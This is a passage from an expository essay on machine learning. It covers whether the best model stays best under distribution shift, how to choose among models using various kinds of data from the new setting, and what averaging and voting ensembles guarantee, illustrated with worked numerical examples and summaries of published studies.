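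Finally, researchers need to choose the tasks before they see results and keep those tasks out of the pretraining data. Otherwise they can support either side by picking datasets that suit it. The tasks should cover several fields and a wide range of data sizes. If Goldblum and colleagues are right, a general architecture's loss divided by a specialised one's should approach 1 in nearly every field at the data sizes people have in practice. If Teney and colleagues are right, this ratio should stay well above 1 in many fields, or grow, as it did for molecules in the comparison by Ngo and Ravanbakhsh.

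## Does the best model stay best when the data change?

Held-out data show which model does best as long as new examples come from the same source as the training set. After a distribution shift, a model's accuracy may depend on inputs the training set did not cover. The training data alone do not determine the labels of those inputs, which is the situation the no free lunch theorem describes.

### Two rules that fit equally well

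Suppose two models learn to sort blocks into a left bin and a right bin. Every training block is either a red square, which belongs on the left, or a blue circle, which belongs on the right. One model sorts by shape and the other by colour. Both score 100% on the training blocks and on any held-out blocks of the same two kinds.

If shape is what matters and the supplier starts painting blocks at random, half of the new blocks will be red circles or blue squares. The shape model still scores 100%, but the colour model puts that half in the wrong bins and scores 50%. If colour is what matters instead and the supplier starts cutting shapes at random, the colour model scores 100% and the shape model 50%.

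The red circles and blue squares play the same role as the two unseen bowls of oatmeal. Four targets fit the training data, and each model's error on the new kinds of block, averaged over those four targets, is 1/2.

More red squares and blue circles would leave the two models tied, however many there were. With enough data of the same kind, a learner that memorises its examples approaches zero risk, because every input that matters eventually turns up.

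Held-out data can even favour the model that does worse after the shift. Suppose the supplier cuts some blocks badly, so that shape indicates the right bin 90% of the time, both before and after the shift. Colour indicates it 95% of the time in training and 50% afterwards. The colour model is then 5 points more accurate than the shape model on held-out data, but 40 points less accurate after the shift. A model that goes by colour for a random share s of blocks, and by shape for the rest, has an accuracy of 90 + 5s per cent before the shift and 90 − 40s per cent after it, so it loses eight points after the shift for every point it gains before it.

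### What a learner has to assume

Ben-David, Luu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, asked which assumptions prevent such failures. Their learner receives labelled examples from the training distribution and unlabelled examples from the new one. It also has a model class, and aims to do nearly as well on the new data as the best rule in that class. They examined three common assumptions:

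- **Similar inputs.** For any two rules in the class, the inputs on which they disagree are about as common after the shift as before it.
- **A shared rule.** Some single rule in the class has a low error on both distributions.
- **Covariate shift.** Each input has the same label probabilities before and after.

Similar inputs and a shared rule are enough together. An earlier theorem, from 2006, bounds how far any rule's error can change:

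|error after − error before| ≤ λ + d.

Here λ is the smallest sum of errors before and after the shift that any single rule achieves, and d is twice the largest change in how often any two rules disagree. If λ is 3% and d is 4%, a rule with an error of 5% before the shift has an error of at most 12% after it.

Covariate shift cannot replace either of the other two assumptions. In the blocks example, no kind of block changes its bin, so covariate shift holds, and the shape rule is perfect before and after the shift. But the inputs are not similar. The shape and colour rules disagree on 0% of the training blocks and 50% of the new ones, so d is 100% and the bound is useless. The learner receives the same data whether shape or colour determines the bin. Whatever rule it returns, its errors on the new blocks in the two cases add up to at least 50%, so its error is at least 25% in one of them.

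Without a shared rule, a learner can do badly on new data even when the inputs are similar. Suppose bowls of oatmeal weigh between 1 and 1,000 grams, and the class contains rules of the form "tasty below a certain weight". The training bowls all weigh an odd number of grams and are not tasty, while the new bowls all weigh an even number. Any range of weights contains almost the same share of both groups, so the inputs are similar. Covariate shift holds automatically, because no weight occurs in both groups. But the new bowls could all be tasty or all not, and the learner's error rates on them in these two cases add up to 100%.

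The general theorems show that, for every learner and any number of examples, some shift that satisfies the two remaining assumptions gives the learner an error of at least 50% with probability at least 1/2. The theorem that drops the shared-rule assumption applies to any class whose VC dimension is much smaller than the number of possible inputs. The theorem that drops the similar-inputs assumption applies to classes that contain at least three nested rules, such as the weight thresholds.

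Taste is unlikely to depend on whether a bowl's weight is odd or even, but ruling this out takes a further assumption, such as that bowls of nearly equal weight taste alike. Ben-David and colleagues conclude that researchers need to find and formalise the assumptions experts rely on when adaptation works.

One popular remedy gives more weight to training examples that resemble the new data. Suppose the training bowls are spread evenly from 1 to 1,000 grams, and all are tasty except those from 971 to 990 grams. Ordinary training chooses "tasty below 971 grams" over "always tasty", because the first rule is wrong about 1% of the bowls and the second about 2%. If the new bowls all weigh more than 990 grams, reweighting chooses "always tasty" instead. This cuts the error on the new bowls from 100% to 0% if heavy bowls are still tasty, but raises it from 0% to 100% if people have stopped liking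 them. The new bowls look the same in both cases, so without labels they can't show whether reweighting will help.

Ben-David and Urner, in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation*, proved that even under very strong assumptions, the number of examples a learner needs to adapt to a new distribution can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. Most of these can be unlabelled examples from the new distribution, which are often easy to collect. One common method looks for features that have the same distribution before and after the shift. Zhao, Tachet Des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation*, constructed a case where a model with such features and a low training error still fails on the new data.

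### Training sets that hide the difference

*Hierarchical Domain Generalization* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies learners that train on a finite part of an infinite set of inputs. A typical case is a model that trains on adding numbers of up to five digits and then has to add longer ones. The learner sees the correct label of every input in the training part, so noise and unlucky samples don't affect the result. It succeeds if it recovers the target function exactly on all inputs.

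Their no free lunch theorem applies to any class with at least three yes-or-no rules, and follows from looking at where the rules agree.

1. Take three different rules. There are only two possible answers, so at least two of the rules agree on every input.
2. Every input therefore belongs to at least one of three agreement sets, one for each pair of rules. Since there are infinitely many inputs, at least one of these sets is infinite.
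3. Choose a training set of any size from that infinite set. The two rules that agree there give it identical labels.
4. The learner has to return the same answer whichever of the two is the target, so it fails on at least one.

For example, the rules "multiple of 2" and "multiple of 4" give the same answer for every odd number and every multiple of 4. A million training examples of those kinds cannot distinguish the two rules, but the single number 6 can. In the earlier oatmeal guarantee, 44 bowls were enough for a class of four rules only because the new bowls came from the same distribution as the training bowls.

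However, if researchers fix in advance the order in which training covers the inputs, then for any finite class there is a point in that order after which the data are enough to identify the target. For example, if the target is a finite automaton (a simple machine that reads a string one symbol at a time) with at most q internal states, seeing every string of length up to 2q − 2 is enough. Yang and colleagues stress that such a bound holds only for the order it was calculated for. A bound for inputs ordered by length doesn't apply to the same class when inputs are ordered by the difficulty of a theorem or the number of steps in a plan, and changing the order can make the required amount of data grow arbitrarily fast.

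The problem remains even if we accept a small error instead of requiring exact recovery. But if training examples are sampled randomly and every possible input has some chance of appearing, a large enough sample will almost certainly bring the error close to zero for any finite class. If some inputs can never appear, a learner may see infinitely many different examples without seeing the ones that matter.

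All these theorems describe the worst case, in which someone chooses the shift to defeat the learner. Real shifts have other causes, so only experiments can show how often they change which model is best.

### Accuracy before and after a shift often rises together

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour methods and random forests to large neural networks. They plotted each model's out-of-distribution accuracy against its in-distribution accuracy after a probit rescaling, which converts a percentage to the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve.

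On many shifts, plotting models' accuracy on the new data against their accuracy on the original data gave points almost exactly on a rising line. R², which is 1 for a perfect line, was 0.997 for 1,060 models trained on the CIFAR-10 photographs and tested on a new set that other researchers had collected in the same way. It was 0.984 for 162 models trained on satellite images from 2002 to 2013 and tested on images from 2016 to 2018. Old and new kinds of model fell on the same line, and changing a model's size, training time or amount of training data only moved it along the line. The models lost accuracy after these shifts, but those that had been most accurate before were still the most accurate.

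*Data Curation Matters* (2025) describes using this line to predict a model's accuracy after the shift from its accuracy before. R² helps in judging how far to trust the prediction.

Miller and colleagues offer a simple explanation. Suppose the examples of two classes form two round clouds in a space with very many dimensions, and the shift moves the clouds in a random direction and changes their spread. A random direction in such a space is almost perpendicular to any direction that a model uses to separate the classes, so the shift affects all models alike. For linear classifiers, the rescaled accuracy after the shift is then close to a constant times the rescaled accuracy before it. If the constant is 0.7, a model with 95% accuracy falls to about 87.5%, and one with 90% falls to about 81.5%.

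This explanation predicts that the line will break down if the shift changes the shape of the clouds. The researchers tested this by adding random noise to the CIFAR-10 photographs. R² was 0.44 when the noise was equally strong in all directions and 0.93 when it varied in the same pattern as the photographs.

Other exceptions were harder to explain. In Camelyon17, a collection of tissue images, the task is to detect tumours in samples from a hospital that is not in the training set. Among models with 95% accuracy on the training hospitals, accuracy on the new hospital ranged from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95%. Pretrained networks stayed on the same line as the others on the satellite images, but they formed a line of their own on photographs from automatic wildlife cameras, perhaps because their pretraining data included more varied viewpoints.

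### When a gain before the shift becomes a loss after it

Damien Teney and a different group of co-authors looked for the opposite pattern in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets* (Teney, Oh et al., 2022), again using Camelyon17. They took ten copies of one network that differed only in the random seed used for pretraining, and retrained only the last layer of each. They produced 1,000 models by varying the seed and length of this retraining. They also trained 24,000 more with a method that pushes models to rely on different features.

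For most of the ten networks, longer retraining slightly raised accuracy on the familiar hospitals and lowered it on the new one. The pattern was clearer among the more varied models, where both accuracies rose together at first, but beyond a certain point further gains on the familiar hospitals came with losses on the new one.

Teney and colleagues attribute this to features that predict the label in training but mislead once the data change, like colour in the noisy version of the block example. They prove that, in a simple linear model, adding such a feature lowers the error before the shift but raises it after a large enough shift. More data from the same source would not fix this, because a larger sample has the same misleading pattern.

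They also suggest why earlier studies had not found the pattern. When they plotted all ten networks together and kept only the models retrained for ten epochs (passes through the data), the decline disappeared. The remaining models formed a vertical band, with similar accuracy on familiar hospitals and very different accuracy on the new one. Comparing only fully trained models would therefore hide any trade-off.

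The researchers found inverse patterns to varying degrees on four of five other datasets, including one of scientific papers sorted by date. These results show that the pattern is real but not how common it is, because they chose datasets that people use to study difficult shifts. They say its frequency is hard to estimate. The trade-off on Camelyon17 is not a fixed limit, since methods that build in more knowledge of the task have beaten the researchers' best accuracy on both the familiar hospitals and the new one.

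Teney and colleagues propose that the pattern depends on the size of the shift. After a small shift, such as a new set of photographs collected in the old way, accuracy on the original data and accuracy on the new data rise together. Larger shifts make more features misleading, so the two accuracies may become unrelated or move in opposite directions. After an extreme shift, no model does well on the new data. This ordering, which they call informal, fits the theory of Miller and colleagues, in which the linear relation between the accuracies holds because the direction of the shift is unrelated to what the models learned.

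*One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) reports a similar turning point in a related task, detecting unfamiliar inputs rather than labeling them. Detection improved with in-distribution accuracy up to about 76%, the level of a standard network. Above that level, it declined slightly (rank correlation −0.08).

### Several shifts at once

Real data often change in several ways together. Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, compared 26 methods on 168 pairs of training and test sets, using more than 100,000 models. They built most of the pairs from images with several labelled attributes, which let them control three kinds of change:

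- a spurious correlation, in which an attribute goes with the label in training but not in testing;
- uneven data, in which some attribute values are rare in training;
- unseen data, in which some values do not appear in training at all.

One of their spurious correlations closely resembles the block example. The task was to identify a shape. In 99% of the training images, squares were red, ellipses were yellow and hearts were blue, while the other 1% broke this pattern. In the test images, every colour was equally common for each shape. A model that relied only on colour would therefore score about 99% on held-out data with the training correlation, but about 33% after the shift.

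Spurious correlation was the hardest of the three changes, harder even than the other two combined. Once it was present, adding another kind of change made almost no difference. The methods' rankings were fairly stable, since a method that helped with one kind of change usually helped with the others, even if it was designed for only one. However, the researchers tuned the methods on held-out data from the training distribution. If the objection by Teney and colleagues is right, this may have excluded models that give up some accuracy on that distribution for better accuracy after the shift.

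Pretraining changed the rankings more than the kind of shift did. The table shows average accuracy on three real-world datasets (the satellite images, the wildlife cameras and Camelyon17). ResNets are convolutional networks with extra connections that skip layers, and the number in each name is the number of layers.

| Network | Trained from scratch | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 53.9% | 61.6% |
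| ResNet50 | 52.6% | 67.8% |
| ResNet101 | 47.0% | 67.5% |
| Vision transformer | 50.6% | 70.9% |

Of the four networks, the smallest performed best when trained from scratch and worst after pretraining. Jeon and colleagues recommend data augmentation as the best method overall, but on these datasets its benefit also depended on pretraining. Four kinds of augmentation raised the average accuracy of a ResNet18 from 61.6% to 68.3% when it was pretrained, but lowered it from 53.9% to 51.2% when it was trained from scratch.

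### Drift over a century

Holzinger and Colletti studied how models' performance changes over time. For each dataset, they trained every model on all the data up to a cutoff date, tested it on every period, and repeated this for each possible cutoff. A model's decay is its average performance on the period at the cutoff minus its average on later periods.

Besides the yearbook portraits, they used 300,000 Amazon reviews from 2014 to 2023, where the task was to predict the star rating. They also used scientific papers from 2000 to 2025 in the online archive arXiv, where the task was to choose each paper's subjects from seven categories. They compared networks trained directly on these data with pretrained encoders, which are large networks that turn an image or text into a list of numbers. They froze the encoders' weights and trained only a small layer on top.

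The task on the portraits was to tell boys from girls, so guessing would be about 50% accurate. The table lists seven of the 21 models. The last column shows how much of its advantage over guessing each model lost.

| Model | Accuracy at the cutoff | Accuracy on later years | Decay (points) | Share of advantage lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, large | 92.7% | 79.0% | 13.7 | 32% |
| ResNet, large | 90.0% | 76.1% | 13.9 | 35% |
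| Fully connected, medium | 85.7% | 73.0% | 12.7 | 36% |
| ConvNeXt, frozen encoder | 79.8% | 70.6% | 9.2 | 31% |
| Vision transformer, medium | 76.2% | 66.1% | 10.1 | 39% |
| Fully connected, small | 69.4% | 62.3% | 7.1 | 37% |
| DINOv3, frozen encoder | 65.8% | 57.9% | 7.9 | 50% |

Holzinger and Colletti emphasise the decay column, where convolutional networks lost the most points. They attribute this to the networks' reliance on sharp local details that go out of date quickly. Their maps of which pixels affected the predictions support this explanation, since the convolutional network depended mostly on small areas around the eyes, while a fully connected one relied on pixels across the whole picture. They conclude that the model with the best held-out score is often the least robust in use.

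But a model can lose more accuracy over time than others and still be more accurate than they are. On average, the large convolutional network was the most accurate of the 21 models both at the cutoff and on later years, and the top fourteen models ranked in the same order in both periods. A model that starts near 50%, the accuracy of guessing, also has few points to lose. The DINOv3 encoder lost only 7.9 points, but that was half of its advantage over guessing. The leaders did lose their lead on the most distant years, when every model was close to guessing.

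The results for reviews were similar. A small recurrent network, which reads a text word by word, had the lowest error at the cutoff (0.68, against 0.69 for a small transformer). On later reviews the transformer had the lowest error (0.78), followed by the recurrent network (0.80). DeBERTa, a frozen encoder, decayed the least, but its later error was still higher, at 0.85. The ranking reversed more clearly among models trained only on reviews from the first half of 2014. At the cutoff, the recurrent networks averaged an error of 0.86 and simple networks that ignore word order averaged 0.88. On later reviews the recurrent networks averaged 1.10 and the simple ones 0.99.

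On scientific papers, the networks trained on the data performed almost equally well, and their scores decayed by only 2.7 to 3.4 points on a 100-point scale. Holzinger and Colletti suggest that the pretrained representation these networks shared already contained most of what the task required. DeBERTa, the steadiest model on reviews, was the second least steady on papers, losing 6.5 points. How well a model holds up as the data change therefore depends on the task as well as the model.

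Freezing a pretrained encoder did not always slow the decay either. Among models trained on portraits up to 1944, the frozen encoders lost 21.4 points on later years, while the convolutional networks lost 16.7. For the 1978 cutoff, most models did better on later years than at the cutoff, so the table's averages combine periods of decline and improvement.

The comparison also does not separate inductive bias from size, because the researchers did not match the families in capacity. The small fully connected network had 98,000 weights and lost 7.1 points, while the medium one had 410,000 and lost 12.7, although both make the same assumptions about images. Each frozen encoder had at most about 4,000 weights trained on the portraits, compared with 2.1 million for the large convolutional network. Holzinger and Colletti acknowledge this and note that they ran no formal significance tests. They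 advise choosing an architecture partly by how long it will run before retraining. Their results support this mainly when that time is long, because over shorter periods the models most accurate at the cutoff usually stayed ahead.

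## Can the right model be chosen for a shift?

The guarantee for cross-validation does not hold after a shift, so choosing among models requires a different assumption. The assumptions people can make depend on what they know about the new setting.

### Only training data

Someone with only training data usually picks the model with the lowest held-out error. This works if the shift leaves the ranking of the models unchanged, as it often did in the experiments by Miller and colleagues. But the ranking isn't guaranteed to stay the same. The shape and colour models have the same error on any amount of data like the training set, and Yang and colleagues proved that even a class of three rules has some training set on which every learner fails.

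Such ties are common among ordinary neural networks. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 copies of one convolutional network on ImageNet, changing only the random seed. The copies' accuracy on held-out photographs averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated photographs it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points. The correlation between the two accuracies was too weak to tell from zero, so held-out accuracy was almost no help in picking the copies that handled pixelation best.

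D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models with nearly the same held-out error. This differs from the case of the badly cut blocks, where the wrong model did better on held-out data. An underspecified procedure can return a model that performs well under the shift with no increase in held-out error, but whether it returns one is a matter of luck.

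They found the same problem in networks close to practical use. Ten copies of a network that detects diabetic eye disease performed similarly on the usual test photographs, but varied more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training set. They also trained language models to rate how similar two sentences are. All the models scored between 0.87 and 0.90 on held-out sentences, but the correlation between their gender associations for professions and the real share of women in those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

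D'Amour and colleagues recommend stress tests, which check a model on inputs designed to reveal a particular weakness. A stress test can distinguish between models that otherwise score equally well, but its designer has to know which changes matter.

Researchers have also tried to choose models by internal properties such as flatness, which means that small changes to a network's weights barely change its training error. Many have linked flatness to good performance on new data. Nagarsekar, Bhat and colleagues (2026) tested this idea on biological tasks in *A Generalisation Signal Need Not Be a Model-Selection Signal*, with 48 networks to choose from for each task. On tasks about molecules, ranking the networks by held-out error matched their ranking on the new data fairly well, with rank correlations from 0.44 to 0.77, but on two protein tasks the correlations were 0.01 and −0.10.

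In one of the protein tasks, the training set contained only the weaker half of the variants, while the new data contained stronger ones. The network that did best on the new data was four times as wide as the one with the lowest held-out error. Adding a flatness-related measure to the held-out error made the choice significantly worse.

In all 20 repetitions on the other protein task, the measure picked a network with a lower error than the one chosen using held-out data. But in the typical network it picked, 99.8% of the units were inactive and the predictions were almost the same for every protein. A network that has learned almost nothing can look very flat. These networks had lower errors because hardly any of the working networks beat a constant guess.

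### Knowing what stays the same

Suppose a company has two models that detect pedestrians in camera images. In the training data, 90% of the images were taken by day and 10% by night, but customers will use the system equally by day and by night. Model A is wrong on 2% of day images and 20% of night images. Model B is wrong on 6% of each.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Error by day | 2% | 6% |
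| Error by night | 20% | 6% |
| Ordinary validation (90% day, 10% night) | 3.8% | 6% |
| Reweighted validation (half and half) | 11% | 6% |

Model A scores better in ordinary validation but would make nearly twice as many mistakes as B in use. Reweighting corrects this by multiplying the loss on each held-out example by the frequency of that kind of input in use divided by its frequency in the held-out data. A day image gets a weight of 0.5/0.9, or about 0.56, and a night image gets 0.5/0.1, or 5.

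Sugiyama, Krauledat and Müller (2007), in *Covariate Shift Adaptation by Importance Weighted Cross Validation*, proved that this works for any loss and any kind of model. The main step is a cancellation. If p(x) is the probability of input x in training and q(x) its probability in the new setting, the expected weighted loss on the training distribution is

Σ p(x) · [q(x)/p(x)] · loss(x) = Σ q(x) · loss(x),

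which is the expected loss in the new setting.

In one of their tests, they fitted straight lines to noisy points from a curve, with the new inputs mostly to the right of the training inputs. They then chose among eleven versions of the fitting method. The average error on the new inputs was 0.356 when they chose by ordinary cross-validation and 0.077 when they chose by reweighted cross-validation. Choosing by the true error would have given 0.069.

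The method requires that the relation between inputs and labels stay the same and that every kind of input in the new setting also occur in training. If the company had no night images, q(x)/p(x) would involve dividing by zero, and no weight could reveal A's weakness. The weights must also account for everything that changed. If the customers' nights are foggier than those in the training data, a weight based only on day and night will understate how often A fails.

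Even when both conditions hold, large weights make the estimate noisy. With 1,000 held-out images, about 100 night images carry half the weight in the estimate of A's error, and the estimate has a standard error of about 2 points. If only 1% of the training images were taken at night, the held-out set would have about ten night images, each with a weight of 50. The standard error would be over 6 points, more than the 5-point gap between the models.

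A common compromise when training with weights is to raise each one to a power between 0 and 1. *Handling covariate shift by model averaging* (2026) describes the power as a trade-off between correcting the shift and adding variance. In the camera example, a power of 1/2 gives weights of about 0.75 and 2.24. After dividing by the total weight, A's estimated error is 6.5%. This estimate is less noisy than the fully corrected one but far from the true 11%, and B now looks only slightly better than A.

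Reweighting can make predictions worse when the shift is moderate. *Transporting Predictions via Double Machine Learning* (2025) reports that, in predicting students' outcomes, a model trained without weights made smaller errors on average than every weighted version, even after the researchers trimmed the most extreme weights.

### Several training environments

Sometimes the training data come from several environments, such as different hospitals, and the model has to work in a new one. Researchers call this problem domain generalisation. They have two main ways to choose a model for it:

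- **Pooled validation** holds back some examples from every training environment and picks the model with the lowest error on all of them together. It assumes that the new environment resembles the mixture of old ones.
- **Leave-one-environment-out validation** trains on all environments but one, tests on the one left out, and repeats this for each. It assumes that old and new environments are random draws from a common source, so that the differences among the old ones show what to expect.

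*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) compared the two on seven image datasets. It also tested an "oracle" that chooses a model using labelled examples from the new environment. The study trained 45,900 networks, some in the ordinary way and some with one of eight methods designed for domain generalisation. One of these methods, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for features for which the same final classifier is best in every environment.

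| Way of choosing | Ordinary training, all seven datasets | IRM, all seven datasets | Ordinary training, Colored MNIST | IRM, Colored MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled validation | 67.0% | 66.0% | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| Leave one environment out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 34.2% | 36.3% |
| Oracle | 68.9% | 69.2% | 58.5% | 70.2% |

With careful tuning, ordinary training did about as well as the special methods, none of which beat its average by more than a point under any of the three ways of choosing settings. How the settings were chosen often mattered more than the method. On Colored MNIST, a set of digits whose colour relates to the label differently in each environment, IRM beat ordinary training by nearly 12 points with the oracle but matched it under pooled validation. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that a method for domain generalisation is incomplete until its designers say how to choose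 its settings. They add that every such method relies on an assumption that nobody can test in advance.

Leave-one-environment-out validation did worse on average than pooled validation, even though it seems to better simulate testing in a new environment. Most of the difference came from Colored MNIST. On the other six datasets, ordinary training scored less than a point lower on average with leave-one-environment-out validation.

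One difficulty is that each environment counts as a single example, and there are few environments. Four of the seven datasets have only three training environments each, however many images they contain. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz compared 20 settings for each method. Even if the environments were random draws, the finite-class bound would require more than a thousand of them to estimate each of the 20 models' average accuracy across environments to within 5 points.

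Zaveri (2026), in *When Source-Domain Validation Fails to Transfer*, tried to combine the two approaches in a single rule. The rule kept the 16 best of 64 settings by pooled validation, then picked the one with the highest leave-one-out score after subtracting a penalty for uneven results across environments. Zaveri developed the rule on two sets of images and fixed it before testing it on two others.

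The rule beat pooled validation by 0.444 points on one of these sets, which has four environments, and lost to it by 0.251 points on the other, which has ten. Weighting the two sets equally, the average gain was 0.097 points, with a 95% interval from −0.685 to +0.960. The rule did better in five environments and worse in nine, although its choice had the better leave-one-out score in all 14. In 11 of them, which method did better depended on the random seed used in the final training. Zaveri suggests that leave-one-out scores may be misleading partly because each test model trains on one fewer environment than the final model.

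Pooled validation was hard to beat in this study because its choices were already close to the best. On eight development tasks, the setting it picked averaged about 0.9 points below the best of the 64, while the median setting was 2.8 to 9.5 points below the best. Pooled validation can do much worse on other kinds of shift. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) tested models on new combinations of familiar attributes. Ordinary validation usually chose better than validation on a held-out combination, but the accuracy of its choices still averaged 9.26% below the oracle's.

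### Unlabelled data from the new setting

New inputs without labels are often cheap to collect. They show how the inputs have changed, so they can be used to reweight the training data, but they do not show whether the same input would now have a different label.

Suppose half of the email in a training set is spam. Links appear in 80% of the spam and 20% of the legitimate email. A month later, 74% of new email contains a link. This could be covariate shift, where email with links is still 80% spam and email without links is still 20% spam. It could also be label shift, where spam has risen to 90% of email and links are as common in spam and in legitimate email as before, since 0.9 × 80% + 0.1 × 20% = 74%.

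| Rule | Error under covariate shift | Error under label shift |
|---|---|---|
| Mark mail with links as spam | 20% | 20% |
| Mark everything as spam | 35.6% | 10% |

The better rule depends on which shift took place, and no number of unlabelled emails like these would show which one it was. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved a general version of this in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*. Even someone with complete knowledge of the training distribution and the new inputs cannot determine an arbitrary model's accuracy unless their assumptions about the shift also determine the probability of each label for each input. So no single method of estimating accuracy works for every kind of shift.

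They also proposed a practical method that uses the model's confidence, the probability it gives to its chosen label. If a model is right on 90% of held-out examples, they find the confidence level that 90% of those examples exceed. If 70% of the new inputs exceed that level, they estimate the new accuracy at 70%. Across many shifts in images and text, these estimates were two to four times as accurate as those of earlier methods.

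The method relies on the model becoming less confident as it becomes less accurate. In the block example, a model that sorts by colour would be just as confident about a red circle as about a red square, so its estimated accuracy would stay at 100% even though its real accuracy had fallen to 50%.

*Confidence and Dispersity as Signals* (Deng, Tu and colleagues, 2025) compared twelve scores of this kind, including ones for ranking several models on the same unlabelled data. The best scores combined a model's confidence with how evenly it spread its predictions over the classes. The most reliable was the nuclear norm, a measure from matrix algebra that is highest when a model is certain about every input and predicts each class equally often.

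This helps to expose a model that puts nearly everything in one class, but it also lowers the score of an accurate model if most new inputs really do belong to one class. Suppose 95 of 100 new inputs are of one class and five are of another. A model that classifies every input correctly with full confidence scores 0.85, because its predictions are uneven. A fully confident model that assigns 50 inputs to each class gets the maximum score of 1.00, although at most 55 of its answers can be right. Deng and colleagues found that such scores still worked under moderate imbalance but could fail when it was severe.

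Another approach uses a second model to guess the missing labels. *Pseudo-Labeling for Unsupervised Domain Adaptation with Kernel GLMs* (2026) splits the labelled training data in two. One part trains the candidates, and the other trains a separate model that labels the new inputs. The user then picks the candidate that best matches those labels. The method assumes covariate shift, and a candidate that makes the same mistakes as the labelling model will look better than it is. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) uses a large pretrained model to help estimate performance, because estimates based only on a model's own outputs become less reliable as the shift biases its predictions. The user must then trust the pretrained model instead of the candidate.

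Choosing models without labels has worked poorly in practice. *Consensus-Driven Active Model Selection* (Kay, Van Horn and colleagues, 2025) cites several studies in which scores meant to indicate a model's accuracy on the new data correlated weakly or negatively with that accuracy.

### A few labelled examples from the new setting

Labelled examples from the new setting remove the need for any assumption about how it relates to the old one. If they are a random sample, the finite-class bound applies to them directly. Suppose someone has 20 trained models and wants every error estimate to be within 5 points of the truth, with 95% confidence. Each estimate could be too high or too low, which makes 40 possible failures, so the number of examples n must satisfy

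40 · e^(−2n × 0.05²) ≤ 0.05.

This gives n = ln(800)/0.005, or 1,337 examples. By the same reasoning as for cross-validation, the model with the lowest estimated error is then within 10 points of the best.

The number of examples needed grows slowly with the number of candidate models, from 1,337 for 20 models to 2,120 for 1,000. It grows faster with precision. Guaranteeing a choice within 5 points of the best of 20 models, rather than within 10 points, takes 5,348 examples.

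These numbers cover the worst case with randomly chosen examples. A chooser can often manage with far fewer labels by selecting which examples to label. If two models disagree on 10% of the inputs, only those inputs affect which is more accurate. A random sample of 100 contains about ten of them, and labelling the other 90 or so doesn't help compare the models.

Kay and colleagues built a method called CODA on this idea. It adds up the candidate models' predictions to get a provisional label for each input, then uses these labels to estimate how often each model confuses one class with another. Next, a person labels the input whose label is expected to most reduce the uncertainty about which model is best. CODA updates its estimates after each answer, and the process repeats.

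In tests on 26 image and text tasks, CODA found a model within one percentage point of the best with fewer than 25 labels in over half of the tasks, and with fewer than 100 in over 80%. Earlier methods often needed several hundred to several thousand labels.

CODA's results have no worst-case guarantee like the one for 1,337 examples. Its first estimates are misleading if most of the candidates make the same mistake, and correcting them may take many labels. The researchers had labels for all the data, so they could see when CODA had found a near-best model. Someone using it on new data has to decide when to stop labeling without that information.

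Labels from the new setting can be used to train a model as well as test it. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz point out that the easiest way to classify cartoons would be to collect a small labelled set of them, instead of relying on a model trained on photographs. But a model's error on its training examples is usually lower than its error on new ones, so someone with only a few hundred labels has to divide them between training models and choosing one.

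## Does combining models with different biases avoid the trade-off?

Someone who can't tell which of several models suits a problem can keep them all and combine their predictions. Averaged over all possible targets, this gains nothing. A fixed rule for combining models is itself a learner, like cross-validation, so the theorem applies to it.

In the block example, a rule that follows whichever of the shape and colour models is more confident, or picks one of them at random, has an average error of 1/2 on the new kinds of block, the same as either model alone.

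On real-world problems, a combination of models can outperform all its members when they make mistakes on different inputs and the combining rule usually picks the correct prediction.

### What averaging guarantees

Suppose one model predicts 1, another predicts 3, and the true value is 2.5. Their squared errors are 2.25 and 0.25, which average 1.25. The mean of the two predictions is 2, and its squared error is 0.25. The improvement of 1 equals the spread of the predictions, which is their average squared distance from their mean.

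The same holds for any number of models. Let m be the mean prediction and y the true value, and write each prediction as m + dᵢ. Then

(m + dᵢ − y)² = (m − y)² + 2dᵢ(m − y) + dᵢ².

The deviations dᵢ add up to zero, so the middle term disappears when we average over the models. Rearranging gives

error of the average = average error − spread.

*OPERA* (2026), a paper on analysing biomedical images, calls this the ambiguity decomposition. *Scaling Laws of Ensemble Uncertainty in Language Models* (Ravanbakhsh, Nitchi and Ngo, 2026) uses a version for log loss, in which the combination averages the models' log probabilities.

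The spread is never negative, so the squared error of the average prediction is never larger than the members' average squared error, whatever the true value. This does not contradict the averaged theorem. Under squared loss, guesses in the middle of the range have lower loss on average even when a learner ignores its data, and averaging moves guesses towards the middle.

The guarantee also only compares the combination with the average member, not with the best one. The model that predicted 3 has an error of 0.25 by itself, the same as the averaged prediction. If the true value were 3, that model would have no error and the averaged prediction would have an error of 1.

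Making the models disagree more does not help by itself. If the second model predicts 5 instead of 3, the spread rises from 1 to 4, but the average error rises from 1.25 to 4.25, and the combination's error is still 0.25. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues saw a similar effect in small language models. A penalty that pushed the models apart increased the spread but also made each model worse, which largely cancelled the gain.

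### Voting

Majority voting has no such guarantee. Suppose three models each answer 80% of two-choice questions correctly, and their errors are independent. All three are right 51.2% of the time (0.8³), and exactly two are right 38.4% of the time (3 × 0.8² × 0.2), so the vote is right 89.6% of the time. If the three models are identical, the vote is right 80% of the time.

A majority vote can do worse than its members. Suppose there are ten questions, and the first model is wrong on questions 1 and 2, the second on 1 and 3, and the third on 2 and 3. Each model scores 80%, but two of the three are wrong on each of the first three questions, so the vote scores 70%. If the six mistakes fell on six different questions instead, the vote would score 100%.

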